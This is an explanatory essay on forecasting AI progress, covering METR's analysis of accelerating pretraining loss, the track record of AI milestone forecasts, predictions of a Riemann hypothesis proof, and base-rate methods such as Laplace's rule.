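Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would predict the opposite. They describe the loss as

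$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $E$ is a floor set by the randomness of the text. If computing grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and only in small part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a simple version of this explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of unused computing available. If so, part of the steep fall in loss should be counted toward the flat years before it. Averaged from GPT-4 to about September 2026, the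 loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate instead of seven times.

Pretraining progress was flat in those years, but AI as a whole kept improving. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI improved its models mainly through reinforcement learning, which this measure leaves out. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives o3 a capability score of 149, which is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. Mowshowitz mentions but doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's chart could be a measurement artefact.

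We can't tell what share of the distance OpenAI has covered because the floor $E$ is unknown. If $E$ is 0.60, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 covered 48% of the reduction possible after GPT-4, but if $E$ is 0.70, it covered 71%. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, and each small reduction to bring a larger gain in ability. Progress measured by loss could therefore appear to slow while AI's abilities were improving faster.

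### Data that could tell the causes apart

Each explanation predicts something different once the data include more than scores and dates:

| Cause of acceleration | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Few skills left to learn | Companies speed up at the same level of ability, whatever the date | Accurate scores for many companies' models, on tasks lasting weeks |
| More computing | The acceleration disappears when progress is plotted against computing | Computing used to train and run each model |
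| A new training method | One change of pace when each company adopts the method | Adoption dates, and scores before and after the new stage of training |
| AI that does AI research | Efficiency rises faster as the AI assistants improve, with staff and computing held fixed | Regular measurements of training efficiency, and records of what AI contributed |
| A flaw in the test | Fresh tests of the same ability show no acceleration | New questions and tasks that no company has trained on |

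An experiment would give a clearer answer about AI research than any of these records. A company could give randomly chosen teams an older AI assistant for two months and compare their results with those of the other teams. The experiment would be expensive and would miss gains that spread from one team to another, but its result would not depend on where anyone placed a break in a trend line.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the causes of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration could give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

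## How forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Forecasters usually have to name a date for an AI milestone without knowing which of these causes of acceleration applies, and they have erred in both directions. The dates in the best-known early forecasts were decades too soon. In forecasts made since 2016, the dates for mathematics and written tests have mostly been too late, while some for games and physical tasks have been too early.

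### Seventy years of forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, so his date had moved sixteen years later in the space of eight years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 59% expected computers with adult human intelligence within fifty years.

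These forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong, and people have exaggerated some of them. A magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

More systematic records began with the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, the first of the three that Grace and colleagues compare. The researchers estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students.

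In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four tests. One test, MATH, contains questions from school mathematics competitions. In another, a system must recognise pictures that someone has altered slightly to mislead it. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

The largest of these exercises, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, covered far more than AI. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get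 right and wrong*).

More recent predictions come from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. By June 2026, 17 users had estimated when AI working alone would settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). On an earlier question, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 users forecast whether AI would solve one by July 2025.

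The table compares forecasts from all these sources with what happened. Dates are middle estimates unless it says otherwise.

| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957, Simon | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years later |
| 1962, Good | Intelligence explosion in 1978 | Did not happen | Later |
| 2016, AI researchers | Superhuman play at Angry Birds in 2019 | Researchers still expected it in the future in 2023 | At least 4 years later |
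| 2016, AI researchers | Laundry folding at a shop worker's standard in 2022 | Researchers still expected it in the future in 2023 | Later |
| 2016, AI researchers | Poker at championship level in 2020 | 2019 | About 1 year earlier |
| 2016, AI researchers | Putnam competition in 2050 | 2025 | About 25 years earlier |
| 2021, Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | Faster |
| 2021, Steinhardt's contest | 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 | 67.5% | Faster |
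| 2021, Steinhardt's contest | 70.4% on altered pictures in June 2022 | 66.6% | Slower |
| 2022, superforecasters | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 | 2025 | 10 years earlier |
| 2022, experts | The same gold in 2030 | 2025 | 5 years earlier |
| 2023, AI researchers | Millennium Prize problem after 2033 | 2026 | At least 7 years earlier |
| Before July 2025, Metaculus | 1% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem by then | Did not happen | As expected |
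| June 2026, Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem alone in 2035 | September 2026 | About 9 years earlier |

The last row depends on what counts as completion. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, but the forecasting question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

### What the errors have in common

Most of the tasks that AI mastered earlier than forecast have answers that a computer or an examiner can check easily. The late tasks are more varied. A robot that folds laundry needs hands as well as software, and few companies have a reason to train a system on Angry Birds. Moving every forecast earlier because people tend to underestimate AI would have made the laundry forecast less accurate.

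Participants in Steinhardt's contest expected progress on MATH to accelerate, but they still underestimated it. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and they expected it to pass 50% in 2025. Google's Minerva model passed 50% in 2022, in the last days of the first forecast period. In log-odds, the score rose almost four times as much in that first year as they had forecast.

In the 2022 tournament, participants gave probabilities for AI results at least as good as those that followed:

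| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score that AI reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The MMLU score that AI reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models raised every score at once. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. Because they were linked, the tournament is closer to one large surprise about language models than to four separate ones, which makes it much weaker evidence of a general bias.

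The same participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to remove several hundred thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was closer to 10,000 tonnes. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

In surveys of researchers, the forecast dates for AI milestones first moved later, then earlier. Researchers in the more recent surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year. Since a year had also passed, the expected wait shrank by about two years.

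The wording of the question can matter more than either change. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of beating people at every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. The other half gave the probability of this happening by fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. A forecaster who starts from a survey date therefore has a factor of two in uncertainty before adjusting for a late speed-up.

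### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

Few forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. William Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity (2022) that he had asked a colleague, Larry W., when it would be proved. Larry W., who was only about ten years older than Gasarch, answered "In your lifetime but not in mine". Gasarch doubted that anyone could be so precise.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that there was about a 15% chance of a proof within ten years, or 1.6% a year. He also predicted that AI working on its own would solve none of the Millennium problems in that time.

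Terence Tao's forecast in October 2026 is less clear because reports of it differ. Hindustan Times reports that he thought people and AI might find a proof by 2050, but The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he did not expect one before 2050. Both describe a wait of decades. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he had said in March that he was fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas.

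In 2025 Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would search through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. AI solved hundreds in October 2026. Tao was right that progress would be broad, but he underestimated how soon it would reach the hardest problems.

The closest dates came from Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, who have a commercial interest in them because they run Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, Tenev said that a 43% estimate of the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem was too low. A note on the same interview, *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, gives 2029 as their date for the Riemann hypothesis.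 But founders of AI companies tend to predict rapid progress whether or not it arrives, so one good forecast is weak evidence of good judgement.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Larry W. | In Gasarch's lifetime but not his own |
| 2024 | Harmonic's founders | 2029, by people and AI together |
| October 2025 | Small Manifold market | 14% by 2028 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | December 2059 |
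| Late 2025 or early 2026 | Litt | 15% within ten years |
| February 2026 | The same Manifold market | 25% by 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Tao | Around 2050, or later |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

The 2059 figure appeared beside a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) on whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem. Forecasters gave that a 38% chance at the time. The market figures come from Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, where about 20 people had bet play money. By February they had put most of the probability of a proof on a collaboration between people and AI, and the proof did come from such a collaboration.

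Metaculus' date moved about 24 years closer to the present in twelve months. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next, so such a long drift in one direction suggests that they were reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz offers a simpler explanation, that many users enter a forecast and never update it. He assumes that their real view in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof hugely surprised most people following AI mathematics, himself included.

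### The base rate for 2026

A forecaster with no opinion about zeta functions or AI could have started from the problem's age. Laplace's rule of succession treats the yearly chance of solution, $p$, as unknown and initially gives every value between 0 and 1 the same weight. Each year without a solution makes high values of $p$ less plausible. After $n$ such years, the chance of a solution within the next $m$ is

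$$1-\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

Riemann published the hypothesis in 1859, so by the start of 2026 it had gone 166 full calendar years without a proof. The rule gives a 1/168 chance, or about 0.6%, of a proof in 2026 and a 5.6% chance of one by the end of 2035. The cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until the 2190s.

Two other methods give about the same yearly figure. The half-life of 117 years for conjectures on Wikipedia implies 0.6%. The seven Millennium problems also give 0.6%, with one solution, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, in roughly 157 problem-years by the end of 2025. The agreement is partly luck, since the Millennium figure rests on a single proof and the first of the three figures rests on the age of a single problem.

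The forecasts that now look slow still implied much faster progress than this base rate. A median date of 2035, as of November 2026, implies a yearly chance of about 8%, thirteen times the rate from Laplace's rule. The implied chance for the last six weeks of 2026 is still less than 1%.

Claude's forecast was close to the base rate. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days, compared with 0.065% under Laplace's rule, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its largest mistake was not asking why someone would pose that question. A person who suddenly asks about a proof within 40 days may have heard that one exists.

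### Reasons to go higher

A forecaster could justify a forecast well above 0.6% only by recognizing that AI, rather than human mathematicians, might now solve the problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September showed that AI could solve a Millennium problem, and the October release showed that this was not an isolated success.

The estimated chance of a solution could be much higher when it is based on effort instead of years. If AI systems did a tenth as much serious work on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 as all mathematicians had done since 1859, the chance of a solution that year rises to 9%. If they matched all the earlier work, it rises to 50%. Nobody measured either amount of work, but many experts had avoided working on the problem directly, so the earlier total may have been surprisingly easy to match.

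A second clue became public on 6 October, when OpenAI announced its Stepanov determinant. Alpöge and Claude built on that idea, and Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts with the announcement, as Mowshowitz notes. Litt had told Epoch AI that the last big idea and the finished proof of a famous problem usually come fairly close together. He had also said that mathematicians knew roughly what a proof should look like, because André Weil had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. But according to Litt, people had expected a proof of the original hypothesis soon after Weil's result in the 1940s, so an observer in October had good historical reasons to doubt that a proof was close.

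There was also evidence against a quick proof. Claude's attempts on the hypothesis during the summer had failed. Tao suspected that AI companies were already trying everything they had on it, so each week without an announcement was slight evidence that a proof was not close.

Suppose that in mid-October a forecaster gave a 20% chance that the new models could prove something this hard, and a 50% chance that, if they could, somebody would do so by the end of the year. The combined forecast would be 10%, more than fifteen times the base rate for a whole year. A forecast above 50% would have required private knowledge. Alpöge had the full result on 16 November and published it on 20 November, so for those four days the best forecast available inside Anthropic was close to 100%.

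After the proof, betting markets raised the chance of an answer to P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within about a week, according to a report Mowshowitz quotes. To justify that change, the news would have to be at least 19 times as likely if an answer is coming by then as if it isn't. Mowshowitz calls the change an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. He also thinks the market's 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days is too high.

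### Late speed-ups in four forecasting methods

Laplace's rule has a technical fault that matters for young problems. Suppose a problem has been open for one year. Counting in years, the chance of a solution in the next year is 1 in 3, but counting in months it is 48%. Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil removed this dependence in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022). For a problem that has been open for time $T$, the chance of a solution within a further time $t$ becomes

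$$\frac{t}{T+t},$$

whatever the unit. The one-year-old problem gets 50%. For the Riemann hypothesis the correction hardly matters, since 1/168 becomes 1/167.

Both versions make the yearly chance of a solution fall as a problem ages, so they assume the opposite of a late speed-up. Forecasters can change this assumption by giving later years more weight, for example because more people are working on the problem. If each year counts for 5% more than the one before, the chance of a Riemann proof in 2026 is about 5%, and the time needed to reach a 50% chance of a proof falls from 166 years to 14. If each year counts for 0.5% less than the one before, the chance that anyone ever finds a proof is 44%.

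Davidson's semi-informative priors replace Laplace's starting assumption, under which a problem has a 50% chance of being solved in its first year. For AGI, Davidson's central choice was a first-year chance of 1 in 300, based on how often comparable achievements had occurred. After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of reaching it in the next 16 is

$$\frac{16}{299+64+16}\approx 4\%,$$

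which matches Davidson's calendar-year estimate for 2036. If every year after 2025 counted as three because research had sped up, the answer would be 9%. If every year counted as a third, it would be 2%. The starting assumption limits how far a late speed-up can move the result, which protects against wishful thinking but also makes the method slow to react to a real change.

Trend extrapolation needs a measure that continues smoothly to the goal. It works well when one known input limits progress. Litt says that some computational number theorists predict the year of a solution by estimating when computers will be fast enough, and that their predictions are reasonably accurate. One such problem is finding three cubes that add up to a given whole number, where researchers know the search method and how much computing it takes.

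Whether progress in AI time horizons speeds up or slows down matters little for forecasts a year or so ahead, but a lot for forecasts a decade ahead. Three doublings would lengthen the time horizon from 16 hours to about three working weeks. This would take 12 months at a steady four months per doubling, 11 months if each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, and 15 months if each were 20% longer. Ten doublings would lengthen it to about eight working years, which would take 40 months at the steady pace, 26 months with the shortening doublings, and 104 months with the lengthening ones.

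In the fourth method, the forecaster picks a test that AI is about to master and lists the abilities AI would still need to reach the milestone. For automated AI research, these might include handling much longer projects, working in very large codebases, and doing work where good feedback is scarce. The forecaster estimates how long each gap will take to close, then adds up the times, or uses the longest one if companies can work on all the gaps at once.

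If four gaps take six months each and are closed one after another, the total is 24 months. If the first still takes six months but AI helps with the research, so that each later gap takes 20% less time than the one before, the total is about 18 months. If each later gap instead takes 50% more time than the one before, the total is about 49 months. Companies usually turn whatever they can measure into a test and train on it, so the remaining gaps tend to be hard to measure, and progress on them may be slower than past test scores suggest. The list of gaps may also be incomplete.

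| Method and example | Steady pace | Late speed-up | Late slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-type rule: wait for an even chance of a Riemann proof, from 2026 | 166 years | 14 years | Never reached |
| Semi-informative prior: chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2021 | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| Trend: three doublings of time horizon | 12 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Trend: ten doublings of time horizon | 40 months | 26 months | 104 months |
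| List of four gaps | 24 months | 18 months | 49 months |

The sizes of the speed-ups and slow-downs are invented, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Forecasters can't use the methods alone to choose a column; they also need evidence about what is driving progress. The Riemann case shows that evidence about the solver can matter far more than the record of work on the problem.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

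METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked people to forecast an acceleration directly. The participants were eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing used and the efficiency of the methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing as an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. If it grew tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, matching those six years of growth in two would require a threefold acceleration, to a thousandfold a year.

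The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The deadline makes the question stricter than it sounds, because the last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. If progress continued at its old pace through 2027, five years' worth of progress at that pace would have to happen in 2028.

The participants then considered hypothetical results. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median forecast would barely change, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. Success on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, had little effect on either group's forecasts because many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but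 some superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

With only 18 participants, one or two different people could have changed these medians noticeably. METR says that the experts do not represent AI specialists in general and that some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. Opinion was also unsettled in the larger 2023 survey. The median respondent saw about an even chance that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median answer was 20% when Grace and colleagues asked about the chance of a dramatic rise in the pace of progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

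The pilot's main question is still unanswered. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is the closest thing to an early result. But the estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure, and the speed-up would have to grow considerably to average threefold over two years.
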